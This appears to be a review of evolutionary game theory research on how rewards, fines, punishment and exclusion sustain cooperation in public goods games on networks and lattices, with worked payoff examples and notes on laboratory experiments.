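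The influence scheme also excludes more players than one might expect from its thresholds. By a standard estimate, the largest hub in a Barabási–Albert network of 5,000 players has about 140 neighbours, and a threshold of one tenth of that degree leaves only about 3% of players eligible. Both papers also combine the neighbourhood scheme with an influence threshold of 0.05. This threshold leaves out roughly nine in ten players, including the half who have only two neighbours, although Cimpeanu and colleagues describe it as leaving out the bottom 5%.

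On networks with little clustering, the combined scheme avoided the harmful effects of rewards, and on clustered networks it cost slightly less than the neighbourhood scheme alone. It therefore suits an institution that doesn't know how clustered its network is. However, if the institution can afford very large rewards on a network with little clustering, the neighbourhood scheme alone produces more cooperation.

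*Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) studies how to divide a limited budget in a public goods game on a scale-free network. It finds that hubs should receive larger rewards than other players when the multiplier r is large. This is compatible with the poor results of paying only hubs, because an institution can pay hubs more while still paying everyone else.

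### When a larger reward lowers cooperation

In the earlier simulations, higher rewards never reduced cooperation on the lattice or in well-mixed populations, but on scale-free networks they sometimes do. For example, this can happen under the population scheme on a network with little clustering, when the institution pays a reward of 5 whenever at most 80% of players cooperate. In some runs, the population then goes through long cycles and has fewer cooperators than it would have had without the institution.

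According to both papers, this happens because a moderate reward keeps some cooperators alive in groups dominated by defectors. The reward is too small for the cooperators to convert the group, but they still provide income for the defectors.

For example, suppose a defecting hub has one well-connected neighbour who cooperates and earns 20 from other cooperators. Suppose also that the hub's other neighbours all defect without a reward, but a reward of 5 keeps 19 of them cooperating. Without the reward, the hub earns only 1.8 and copies the cooperator. With it, the hub earns 20 × 1.8 = 36 and the well-connected cooperator earns 25, so the cooperator copies the hub. If the hub still has 20 cooperating neighbours, a reward above 16 puts the cooperator ahead again. A moderate reward therefore harms cooperation here, while no reward or a large one helps it.

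The neighbourhood scheme causes this harm over the widest range of settings on networks with little clustering. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* reports that the influence scheme can reduce cooperation on these networks if the threshold is about 0.1 and the reward is small or intermediate, but Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that it never does.

Some of the measured harm would have ended if the simulations had run longer. The runs in which players copied the highest scorer stopped after 75 generations, and the reported results are averages over the last 25. Many of the harmful cycles would have ended in full cooperation after about 250 generations, though at enormous cost.

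The 2019 paper predicted that random copying would reduce or eliminate these cycles, as it had on the lattice. Cimpeanu and colleagues found the opposite in runs of 500 generations with 2,000 players and noise K = 0.1. With random copying, insufficient rewards could reduce cooperation on clustered networks as well. The neighbourhood scheme was the most likely to reduce cooperation, but with large enough rewards it was also the cheapest way to reach the highest levels of cooperation. For any target level, the cheapest successful schemes still cost at most a tenth as much on the clustered networks.

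### Rewards first, fines later

An institution can also switch from rewarding cooperators to fining defectors. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) studies this policy in a public goods game with groups of n players. The institution has a fixed budget of nδ per group. It divides any money for rewards equally among the group's cooperators and any money for fines equally among its defectors, so each reward or fine is larger when fewer players share it.

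Let x be the share of cooperators in a large well-mixed population, and assume that a unit of money changes a payoff by one unit under either tool. Spending the whole budget on rewards reduces the defectors' advantage by

δ × (1 − (1 − x)^n)/x,

and spending it all on fines reduces it by

δ × (1 − x^n)/(1 − x).

With five players per group and 10% cooperation, the effect is 4.10δ for rewards and 1.11δ for fines, so rewards are nearly four times as effective. At 90% cooperation the numbers are reversed, and at 50% they are equal. A mixture gives a weighted average of the two, so it never does better than the more effective tool. The best policy therefore uses only rewards below 50% cooperation and only fines above it. Chen and colleagues prove that this switching point does not depend on the budget or the multiplier r. If fines have more effect per unit of money, the switch should come at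 a lower level of cooperation.

For r = 2 and c = 1, a defector earns 0.6 more than a cooperator before incentives. The formulas then give the budget per player that each policy needs:

| Policy | For a few cooperators to spread | To protect full cooperation from a few defectors | To reach full cooperation from any mixed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fines only | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
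| Rewards, then fines | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Chen and colleagues then simulated the policy on a 100 × 100 lattice under the Fermi rule, starting with a single cooperator. The institution decided separately for each group of five whether to give rewards or fines, based on how many members cooperated. With r = 2, a budget of 0.22 per player was enough for full cooperation, although it would be too small in a well-mixed population. Spending the same budget only on rewards produced scattered groups of cooperators with defectors among them.

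The lattice helps because cooperators can be a local majority while still rare overall. Rewards first create small groups of cooperators. Once cooperators outnumber defectors in a neighbourhood, the institution starts fining the defectors there, and the groups solidify and expand. Switching from rewards to fines based on local cooperation established full cooperation more readily than switching based on the population average.

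The policy was also the cheapest of the three for establishing cooperation, and about as cheap as fines for removing a defector who appeared later. Removing such a defector with rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much, because the institution had to keep rewarding groups in which everyone already cooperated.

The proof that an abrupt switch is best covers only well-mixed populations. On the lattice, the evidence comes from simulations that compared an abrupt switch with a gradual shift from rewards to fines and tried different switching points. The best switching point was again about 50%. The results also held when players had eight neighbours, when they updated one at a time, and when players or the institution made errors.

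### Why local targeting can beat the constant payment

Wang and colleagues derived that a constant payment is the cheapest incentive among those that pay all cooperators the same amount. This is consistent with the lattice simulations, where a payment that depends on a cooperator's neighbours costs far less than paying everyone.

Their own example, in which cooperation rises from 50% to 99%, shows how much this restriction can matter. Under pairwise comparison, the institution could stop paying cooperators without a defecting neighbour, and cooperation would spread just as fast. By the pair approximation, these cooperators make up 20% of cooperators at the start and 97% at the end. The effect on the total is large:

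| Who receives the reward | Total payments | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | 235,000 | 82.1 million |
| Cooperators with a defecting neighbour | 61,000 | 7.8 million |

The neighbourhood scheme costs less by either measure, so the restriction to equal payments is enough to explain its advantage. The reward sizes in the two studies cannot be compared, however, because the games differ and only Wang and colleagues square the cost and have the institution pay per interaction.

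Withholding rewards from cooperators whose neighbours all cooperate saves money, but under some update rules it can also reduce cooperation. Under death-birth updating, such a cooperator may still compete with a defector two steps away for the place of a neighbour who dies. Rewarding it then helps cooperation, and the institution would have to weigh that benefit against the cost.

Local targeting also requires more information, because the institution must know who interacts with whom as well as who cooperates. None of the lattice or scale-free simulations include the cost of collecting this information. In the noisy lattice example, the institution could spend up to about 1.9 million on it before local targeting lost its advantage. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026) models such a cost. A government must divide a budget raised through taxes between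 bonuses for cooperators and the technology to identify them. In that model, cooperation is considerably harder to achieve when players differ in how they make decisions than it is under the standard equations of evolutionary game theory.

### Searching for better schemes

A simulation can show that one scheme costs less than another in the cases tried, but it can't rule out a cheaper one. Han and colleagues' neighbourhood scheme has only two adjustable numbers, the reward and the threshold. They found slightly cheaper schemes by assuming that the institution can see every player's score. In these schemes, the institution pays a cooperator just enough to outscore its best-scoring defecting neighbour, plus a little more if that is needed to make the neighbour switch to cooperating.

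The institution could instead pay a graded reward that raises the score of every cooperator with a defecting neighbour to just above 4b. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours would then be paid slightly more than 4b − m. No defector can outscore a paid cooperator, so cooperators never switch, and every defector next to a cooperator starts cooperating. This guarantees full cooperation from any start with at least one cooperator, including the chessboard. Each cooperator beside a lone defector is paid about 4.2, compared with 5.2 under the flat reward. But isolated cooperators are paid more than 7, so only a simulation or a longer calculation could show which scheme is cheaper overall.

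The number of runs also limits what simulations can show, because a scheme that succeeds in all 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The lattice and scale-free studies mainly use one temptation value, b = 1.8, and start with half the players cooperating. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* aims to maximise welfare instead, but still compares chosen schemes by simulation.

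Computer searches can cover a wider range of policies, but how well a policy does depends on what it is compared with. In the comparison that favoured their individual incentives, Aurachman and Punzo set the constant incentive at 1.6, just above the minimum of 1.5 needed to make cooperating more profitable than defecting at every level of cooperation. When cost depends on the square of the incentive, a constant this close to the minimum is expensive because it works slowly. In the well-mixed version of their model, a constant of 2.5 would cost at most about 3% more than their varying incentive at any level of cooperation between 10% and 90%. Most of the individual incentives' advantage could therefore come from comparing them with a poorly chosen constant.

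*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) uses machine learning to search for a policy. In its model, 50 players contribute to shared pools, one centred on each player. The contributions grow, and a planner divides each pool among the player at its centre and that player's neighbours. Players whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute. The planner is a neural network whose input includes the links between players, and it is trained by trial and error to maximise average resources.

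Dividing all pools equally led to almost no cooperation. Dividing them in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50% but caused great inequality. On scale-free networks, the trained planner achieved nearly full cooperation over 200 steps, with less than half the inequality of the proportional rule.

The planner found this policy only with guidance. In eight training runs without it, cooperation averaged only 5%. When the planner first imitated three hand-made rules, seven of the eight runs ended with more than 90% cooperation. The planner also became less reliable on new random and small-world networks over 20,000 steps.

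Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner's behaviour with a simpler rule based on local resources and the degree of the player at the centre of each pool. The rule sometimes leaves more for the central player when that player has few connections, mostly rewards contributions when the central player has middle degree, and divides resources more equally around hubs when resources are plentiful. On the new networks, this rule sustained cooperation more reliably than the planner did, so the training had not found the best policy for them. The planner only divides resources that the players produce and does not minimise an outside institution's spending, so finding the cheapest incentive would need a different objective.

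## What happens when players reward and punish each other?

Players can also fine defectors or reward cooperators at their own expense. This creates another free-rider problem, because everyone gains when sanctions turn defectors into cooperators, but only those who impose the sanctions pay for them. Cooperators who contribute to the public good but not to sanctions are called second-order free-riders. In a well-mixed population that contains defectors, second-order free-riders earn more than punishers and replace them. Defectors then replace the free-riders, because no punishers remain.

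On a network, punishers can escape this fate by living apart from free-riders. Most of the evidence comes from simulations by Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and their co-authors, who used the same design in several studies. Each player on a square lattice has four neighbours and takes part in five overlapping five-player public goods games. A cooperator contributes 1 to each game, and r is again the factor by which contributions grow. Players update their strategies one at a time by the Fermi function with noise K = 0.5. Without sanctions, cooperators survive on this lattice only if r exceeds 3.74, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population.

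### Punishers in separate clusters

In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) gave players four strategies. Plain cooperators and plain defectors never punish. "Moralists" contribute and punish defectors, while "immoralists" defect but punish other defectors. In each game, a punisher fines every defector φ/4 and loses s/4 for each fine, so φ measures the fine and s the cost of punishing.

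The effect of punishment depends on how players are arranged. Adding up a moralist's five games and those of a neighbouring defector gives:

| Arrangement | Moralist pays | Neighbouring defector loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lone moralist among defectors | 5s | φ/2 |
| Straight border between the two | 7s/4 | 7φ/4 |
| Lone defector among moralists | s/2 | 5φ |

Moralists therefore do well in a block but badly when scattered. If φ is larger than s, moralists at a straight border with defectors compete better against them than plain cooperators would.

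In one run with r = 4.4 and φ = s = 0.1, defectors were the most common type after 10 rounds. After 100 rounds, plain cooperators were the most common and the immoralists had almost disappeared. By round 500, plain cooperators and moralists had formed separate clusters with defectors between them, so the two hardly competed directly. Defectors invaded the plain cooperators' clusters, and moralists took over the ground the cooperators lost. By round 2,000, the plain cooperators were gone and a few defectors survived among a large majority of moralists. Since the fine equalled the cost, the moralists' advantage must have come from places where they outnumbered the defectors.

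Helbing and colleagues mapped the outcomes for r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4. Only defectors survive when r is low and the fine is small relative to the cost. At all three values of r, moralists displace everyone else if the fine is large enough, and a higher r reduces the fine needed. At the two higher values, moralists and defectors can also coexist. Immoralists survive only when the cost of punishing is very low, for example with r = 3.5, φ = 0.12 and s = 0.005. They benefit from the moralists' contributions and help to fine the plain defectors. Moralists also displaced plain cooperators in larger groups of up to 25 players and on random networks with four neighbours per player.

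With a high fine, the defectors disappear before the second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish. Moralists then have nobody to punish and earn the same as the free-riders, so copying favors neither strategy. Some simulations of 160,000 players needed up to ten million rounds to settle. Helbing and colleagues describe this phase as a win for the moralists, who are in the majority by then. But when copying on a lattice is neutral, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its current share, so moralists who hold 90% of the places still have a 10% chance of dying out. Rare mutations that keep producing a few defectors give the moralists an advantage again, which makes their victory faster and more certain.

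### Paying into a punishment pool

Moralists are peer punishers, who pay only when they punish someone. A pool punisher instead pays into a fund in advance, just as taxpayers support a police force whether or not anyone commits a crime. In Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, each pool punisher contributes to the public good and also pays s in every game. A defector loses φ in any game with at least one pool punisher, and additional pool punishers don't increase this fine.

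At a straight border, a defector shares four of its five games with a pool punisher and loses 4φ in fines, while the punisher opposite loses 5s in punishment costs. Each extra unit of cost therefore requires 5/4 extra units of fine to offset it. In the simulations with r = 2, the boundary between the parameter values that produce all defectors and those that produce all pool punishers approaches this slope when noise is low.

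Plain cooperators always earn more than pool punishers in the same position, even when there are no defectors. At low cost, a rising fine leads to these outcomes:

| r | s | What survives as the fine rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.01 | Defectors; then defectors and punishers; then punishers alone; then all three types |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | Defectors; then defectors and punishers; then all three types |
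| 3.8 | 0.05 | Defectors and plain cooperators; then defectors and punishers; then all three types |

The three types survive together through cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. Pool punishers invade areas held by defectors, plain cooperators invade those held by pool punishers, and defectors invade those held by plain cooperators. Each type loses ground in some places while gaining it in others, so none disappears if the lattice is large enough.

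In such a cycle, an incentive can help a strategy other than the intended one. With r = 2.0, raising the fine within the three-type phase reduces the share of pool punishers. The higher fine weakens defectors, so they displace fewer plain cooperators, who then displace more pool punishers. A planner who judged the policy by the number of punishers would conclude that heavier fines had failed.

When r is 3.8, pool punishers die out if punishing costs too much. Peer punishers can eliminate defectors at any value of r if the fine is high enough. Peer punishment costs nothing once everyone cooperates, whereas a population of N pool punishers keeps paying 5Ns per round. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* finds that punishing institutions evolve more easily if they can spend the fund on rewards when there is nobody to punish.

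### Rewards between players

In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) replaced punishers with rewarders, who contribute and also reward every other cooperator in their groups. Each reward adds φ/4 to the recipient's payoff and subtracts s/4 from the rewarder's. Plain cooperators, who receive rewards but give none, are again second-order free-riders.

This model also produces cyclic dominance. With r = 2, φ = 0.9 and s = 0.05, total payoffs over five games are:

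| Contest | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Defector facing plain cooperators across a straight border | Defector 2.80, cooperator 2.20 |
| Rewarder facing defectors across a straight border | Rewarder 4.96, defector 2.80 |
| One plain cooperator inside a block of rewarders | Cooperator 9.50, neighbouring rewarder 8.80 |

Defectors therefore invade plain cooperators, rewarders invade defectors, and plain cooperators spread inside blocks of rewarders. But at a straight border between rewarders and plain cooperators, the rewarders earn more because they receive more rewards, so the free-riding cooperators do not displace them completely.

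A moderate reward can produce more cooperation than a high one. With r = 2.0 and s = 0.01, a small reward is enough for rewarders to eliminate defectors. Above a reward of φ = 0.775, plain cooperators can survive among the rewarders, and defectors return because they can exploit these cooperators. The defectors disappear again above about 0.873. With r = 3.5 and s = 0.05, the returning defectors reach 19% of the population. A more productive public good leaves more defectors in this phase because it supports more of the plain cooperators they exploit.

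A tiny change in φ can also decide whether second-order free-riders win. With r = 4.4 and s = 0.001, plain cooperators displaced the rewarders at φ = 0.003, but the rewarders won at φ = 0.004. As with peer punishment, the two types formed separate clusters and competed through how well each did against defectors.

### Punished cooperators and rewarded defectors

In laboratory experiments in several societies, some people who contributed nothing punished those who contributed. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) adds defectors who punish cooperators. These antisocial punishers impose the same fine and pay the same cost as the cooperators who punish defectors.

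At r = 3.8, plain cooperators can survive without sanctions, and antisocial punishers persist only in a tiny range of fines and costs. Antisocial punishers are a serious threat at r = 3.0. If the population contains only the two kinds of punisher, cooperation dies out at every fine and cost.

Adding plain defectors can reverse this result. Antisocial punishers near cooperators give up some of their payoff to punish, while plain defectors do not, so plain defectors displace them. Punishing cooperators can in turn displace the plain defectors. A thin layer of plain defectors therefore forms around each cluster of punishing cooperators and shields it from the antisocial punishers. Szolnoki and Perc tested this with φ = 0.8 and s = 0.3 by placing two clusters of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers, a large one without a layer of plain defectors and a small one with it. The large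 cluster shrank, while the small one grew and took over the lattice.

The rescue depends on population size. In a run with 640,000 players, the punishing cooperators almost died out before one cluster happened to survive inside an area of plain defectors and spread. Szolnoki and Perc regard extinction in smaller populations as a misleading effect of finite size. That is reasonable for a theory of very large populations, but extinction may be the more relevant prediction for a village or a fishery, which has far fewer players.

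Defectors can also reward one another. In *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015), cooperators and defectors run separate reward pools. Each member of a pool contributes 1 in every game, and the total is multiplied by r₂ and shared equally among that pool's members in the group. A lone member only gets its 1 back. In a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of both kinds of rewarder, the rewarding defectors always win if r is below 5. On the lattice, rewards help cooperators even though both pools are equally productive. With r = 3.5, raising r₂ alone can change the outcome from all defectors to all cooperators.

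This happens because players receive a reward only when they are next to others of their own type. A rewarding defector surrounded by rewarding cooperators gets no net reward in any of its five games. If it stays among defectors, it collects rewards but has few cooperators to exploit. Rewards therefore keep the border between the two types nearly straight. Players on either side of a straight border receive a net reward in four of their five games, so the rewards cancel out. The public goods games then give the cooperator 18r/5 − 5 and the defector 7r/5, so the cooperator earns more whenever r exceeds 2.27.

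Random links weaken this protection because they let defectors collect rewards in one group and exploit cooperators in another. Szolnoki and Perc rewired up to half the links and found that rewarding, with r₂ = 2, still helped cooperators more than the unmodified lattice did alone. Even when they rewired every link, cooperators survived at values of r below the well-mixed threshold of 5.

dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, challenged the general claim with an analytical model. Each player cooperates with some probability, and evolution changes that probability in small steps under weak selection. The effect of the network enters through one number, κ, which equals (σ − 1)/(σ + 1), where σ is the structure coefficient from two-player games. In groups of n, rewarding cooperation can invade a population of rewarding defectors only if

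κ > (nr₂ − r)/((n − 1)r).

On a large network where each player has four neighbours and updating is death-birth, κ is about 0.25. With n = 5 and r = 3.8, cooperators can invade without rewards if κ is above 0.08, but if r₂ is 2, κ must be above 0.41. Rewards therefore prevent cooperation from starting here, although they help to maintain it once it is common.

A network can make it harder for cooperation to spread when rewards are very large. Suppose three of a player's four partners are rewarding cooperators and the fourth is a rewarding defector. If the player defects, the lone defector gains a fellow defector and both collect rewards, while the three cooperators keep theirs. With r = 1.1 and r₂ = 8, cooperation spreads on the lattice only if players start with a cooperation probability above 0.63, compared with 0.61 in a well-mixed population. When both values are 4.5, however, the lattice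 lowers this threshold from 0.53 to 0.25.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest because their setups differ. In the 2015 simulations, a quarter of the players started as rewarding cooperators, so clusters could form at once. Dos Santos and Peña instead study a slight change in behaviour in a uniform population. Their players also take part in one game each instead of five and respond only weakly to payoffs. An institution that supports mutual rewards may therefore need to recruit a large group of cooperators at the start.

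### Why these models resist analysis

With three strategies, 100 players have 3^100 configurations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Overlapping groups make the calculation harder because a player's payoff depends on its neighbours' neighbours. One act of copying therefore depends on the strategies of 18 players, compared with eight in games between pairs. Those 18 players can have 387 million combinations of strategies.

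The final outcome also depends on competition between whole spatial patterns. Defectors and pool punishers can form a stable mixture that behaves almost like a single strategy. Szolnoki and colleagues found a cycle in which three patterns invade one another: this mixture, plain defectors, and plain cooperators. At r = 3.5 and s = 0.4, the cycle occurs only for fines between 0.607 and 0.660. Predicting it requires knowing how fast each pattern invades the others, and nobody has a formula for these speeds.

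A simulation can miss the most stable outcome if the lattice is too small for it to form from a random start. Szolnoki and colleagues showed this on a lattice of 390 × 390 players, with r = 2.0, φ = 0.79 and s = 0.1. From a random start, pool punishers took over within 1,000 rounds. When the simulation started with large patches of each strategy, all three types survived in a cycle. This cyclic pattern invaded the pool punishers when placed next to them, so it was the more stable outcome. A random start reliably produces it only on lattices larger than 1,500 × 1,500, or more than two million players.

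Repeated simulations on a small lattice may all miss the winning pattern. In some cases, even 25 million players are too few for it to appear from a random start, although a block of 100 cooperators is enough to start it. Researchers therefore let each combination of strategies settle in its own patch, then remove the barriers and watch which pattern spreads. Three strategies have seven possible combinations and four have fifteen, and one combination may produce more than one pattern.

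Chance can also decide the outcome on a large lattice. With r = 3.5 and s = 0.4, the cycles grow until one type dies out for a range of fines just below 1.30. Pool punishers win if plain cooperators disappear first, and defectors win if pool punishers disappear first. A single average level of cooperation would hide these opposite results.

### Formulas for several strategies

Under weak selection, equations can be derived for any number of strategies and for group games. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) derives them for very large regular networks using the pair approximation. It treats each group game as a whole and lists every combination of strategies among a player's partners. Three strategies and four partners give 15 combinations. The number of averages needed for the equations grows as the square of the number of strategies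 under pairwise comparison and as the cube under death-birth updating.

For peer punishment, they find the fine above which a few punishers can always invade a population of defectors:

φ* = ((k + 1)/3) × (c − rc/(k + 1) + ks) − s.

In this formula each punisher takes the full φ from every defector in the group and pays the full s, without the division by four. With k = 4, r = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.7, the threshold is 4.63. In a well-mixed population no fine is large enough, because a typical defector almost never meets one of the few punishers. On a network with pairwise comparison, by contrast, a punisher competes with the neighbouring defectors it fines.

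In the same example, however, if the fine is below 0.9, punishers need a larger initial share to defeat defectors on the network than in a well-mixed population. Punishers on a network more often have other punishers as neighbors, so they have fewer defectors to fine.

The corresponding threshold for pool punishment is

φ* = ((k + 1)/2) × (c − rc/(k + 1) + s),

which is 2.75 in the example. Above it, the three strategies follow one another in a cycle, as in the simulations.

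These formulas confirm that a network can make punishment viable, but they do not describe the contests between patterns on a lattice. Under weak selection, players form clusters as if payoffs had no effect, so protective layers and alliances between strategies cannot form. The formulas also assume that no three players are all linked to one another. They give the fine needed for punishers to spread, but finding the cheapest fine would also require calculating what punishers spend as they spread.

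### Experiments with people

All these models assume that players copy one another in a particular way, but laboratory experiments give reason to doubt this assumption. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on square lattices. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in ten other groups had new neighbours after every round. People cooperated much less than the models predicted, and the way they changed their choices did not lead to more cooperation when neighbours stayed the same.

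In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed groups of 24 people on five kinds of network, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. The kind of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) ran a much larger test, with 625 people on a lattice and another group on a network with hubs. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* reports that the network with hubs did not increase cooperation in games of 50 to 70 rounds. This is important evidence against applying the scale-free simulations directly to people. If people do not copy high earners, a cooperating hub cannot convert its neighbours as it does in those simulations, and rewards that rely on it doing so may be wasted.

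Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), however, found in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* that cooperation remained high and stable on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded the number of neighbours, k. Cooperation declined when b/c was k or less, and also when the experimenters reshuffled the players. The negative results elsewhere may therefore partly reflect benefits that were too small for the number of neighbours.

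The experiment's results fit death-birth updating, the rule behind b/c > k, better than pairwise comparison or birth-death updating. But they do not show that people update this way, because reciprocity can produce the same condition. A person who must treat all k neighbours alike gives up ck to cooperate. If this persuades just one more neighbour to cooperate in return, the person gains b, so cooperating is worthwhile when b > ck. Reshuffling the players prevents both clustering and reciprocity, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

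This ambiguity makes the cost of incentives uncertain, because the smallest effective reward, c − b/k, is calculated by assuming death-birth updating. If people reciprocate instead, a temporary reward that gets a few neighbours cooperating might be enough, or the reward might make it less clear that a person cooperates willingly. The imitation models cannot be used to predict which would happen.

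Punishment has also done worse among people than in the lattice models. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* describes an experiment by Xuelong Li and colleagues in which three groups each played 50 rounds. Defectors prevailed in the group whose members had new opponents every round. A cluster of cooperators survived in the group with fixed opponents. The third group also had fixed opponents, but the option to punish them did not increase cooperation. The published paper's title makes the stronger claim that punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity.

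One of the researchers suggests that punishment may work better outside the laboratory, where a dominant party can often punish without provoking retaliation. Hokkaido University reports that Li's team warned against applying the results far beyond the experiment. In the model of Helbing and colleagues, moralists punish only defectors, and nobody punishes them for it. Antisocial punishers in later models do punish cooperators, but as a fixed strategy, not in response to an earlier fine. A model of peer punishment among people would need to let players remember who punished them, which would add many more strategies to an already difficult calculation.

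## How does exclusion work on a network?

Players can also try to stop defectors by excluding them. In some models they deny a defector its share of the public good, much as a state suspends a dangerous driver's licence to use the roads. In others they remove the defector from the group, so it misses later games too, or cut their links to it, which changes the network.

### Sharing among fewer people

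*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares exclusion with fines in a large well-mixed population playing the public goods game. An excluder contributes c, as a cooperator does, and also pays γ for each defector in its group. The remaining members share the whole pot. The example below uses the paper's values of r = 3 and c = 1, with groups of five.

A lone contributor puts 1 into the pot, which grows to 3. If it shares the pot with four defectors, each member gets 0.6 and the contributor is 0.4 worse off than if it had not contributed. If it excludes all four at a cost of 0.2 each, it keeps the whole pot and earns 3 − 1 − 0.8 = 1.2. A punisher who spends the same 0.8 on fines still gets only 0.6 from the pot, so it earns −1.2. The table assumes that all the contributors exclude, or that all of them punish, and that each punisher fines each defector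 0.5:

| Defectors in the group | Excluder earns | Excluded defector earns | Punisher earns | Fined defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.1 |

A few excluders can therefore spread through a population of defectors if

γ < (r − 1)c/(n − 1),

which is 0.5 here. In groups of ten the limit falls to 0.22. A few punishers can never spread in this way, however large the fine. At the costs in the table, punishers must start with at least 43% of the population. Excluders need a head start only if exclusion is expensive. At a cost of 1 per defector, they need half the population.

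Exclusion benefits the excluder only if it removes nearly all the defectors. Removing the first of the four raises a lone excluder's share from 0.6 to 0.75, which is less than the 0.2 cost of removing that defector, while removing the last raises it from 1.5 to 3. An excluder who removed only three would lose 0.1 overall. Sasaki and Uchida likewise find that exclusion cannot spread from a few players if each can remove only one defector.

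Failed attempts at exclusion cause the same problem. If each attempt succeeds half the time, a few excluders can spread only if an attempt lowers the excluder's payoff by less than about 0.04. An established population of excluders is much easier to protect, because a lone defector faces four of them. The defector does worse than they do as long as each attempt has more than a 4.5% chance of success.

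### Cooperators who do not exclude

Plain cooperators share the benefits of exclusion without bearing its cost, so in any one group they do at least as well as the excluders. But an excluder always receives its full share, while a cooperator sometimes lands in a group with defectors and no excluder. At a cost of 0.2, excluders earn more on average than plain cooperators until they make up about 31% of the population. This is well above the 4.5% beyond which defectors cannot invade a mixture of the two. If mutation keeps producing a few defectors, the population settles near 31% excluders. But under fines, each new defector reduces the share of punishers, until defectors can take over.

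This result requires defectors to be easy to spot. In *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (2018), excluders pay a fixed monitoring cost even when there is nobody to exclude. When defectors are absent, plain cooperators therefore earn more than excluders and replace them. Pool excluders, like pool punishers, also pay a fixed cost. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the public goods game with pool exclusion* finds that under pool exclusion, cooperators and defectors can coexist in regular oscillations in an infinite well-mixed population.

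### Exclusion against punishment

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, let excluders and punishers compete directly. The population is well-mixed, and players can also become "loners", who stay out of the game for a small fixed income. Mutations are rare. When players always copy someone who earns more, the long-run frequencies depend on which strategy wins each contest and not on the margin, so they have exact formulas. In a population of M players, for example, peer excluders make up (3M + 6)/(5M + 23) of the total over time and peer punishers (2M + 6)/(5M + 23). For 100 players the formulas give:

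| Contest | Excluders | Punishers | Cooperators, defectors and loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer exclusion and peer punishment | 58.5% | 39.4% | 2.1% |
| Pool exclusion and pool punishment | 24.8% | 6.4% | 68.8% |

When all four kinds of sanction compete, peer excluders are the most common. If players also sanction contributors who don't help to provide their kind of sanction, pool excluders take over completely. In Sasaki and Uchida's preliminary simulations, peer excluders who also shut out plain cooperators lost ground to ordinary excluders and cooperators, which suggests that peer exclusion does not gain the same advantage.

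Exclusion never fails in Liu and colleagues' model, which gives it an advantage over a fine of limited size. The frequencies show which strategy prevails, but not which sanction costs less to use.

### Alliances on a lattice

In *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (2017), Szolnoki and Chen modeled exclusion on a square lattice with overlapping groups. Excluders allied with other cooperators could drive out defectors even when excluding reduced their payoffs so much that they would have failed alone. Cooperators who don't exclude anyone can therefore help excluders, though they often undermine punishers.

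Suppose, for example, that a group with r = 3 has one excluder, two plain cooperators and two defectors, and that excluding each defector costs 1.5. The three contributors put in 1 each and share a pot of 9, so each cooperator earns 2. The excluder pays 3 for the two exclusions and earns −1, while the defectors earn 0. Players at the border with defectors will tend to copy the cooperators. If all three contributors were excluders, each would earn −1, which is less than the defectors earn. The alliance needs some excluders to keep the defectors out, but works best when most contributors don't pay for exclusion.

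Taking turns can also reduce the cost of exclusion. Quan, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of asynchronous exclusion for the evolution of cooperation*, assume that exclusion succeeds with probability β and that each attempt costs 0.2 × 10^β, which is 0.25 when β is 0.1 and 1.26 when β is 0.8. Excluders either all act at once or take turns and stop once one succeeds. With four excluders, taking turns cuts the average cost per excluder by 69% when β is 0.8 and by 14% when β is 0.1.

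On a lattice that also includes loners, this saving can change the outcome. Individual runs with β = 0.8 ended as follows:

| r | Excluders act at once | Excluders take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Only loners remain | Cooperators, defectors and loners coexist |
| 2.9 | Only defectors remain | Cooperators and excluders coexist |

With β = 0.1 and r = 3.5, excluders died out under both arrangements. Quan and colleagues also found that for some settings the lattice did not produce more cooperation than a well-mixed population.

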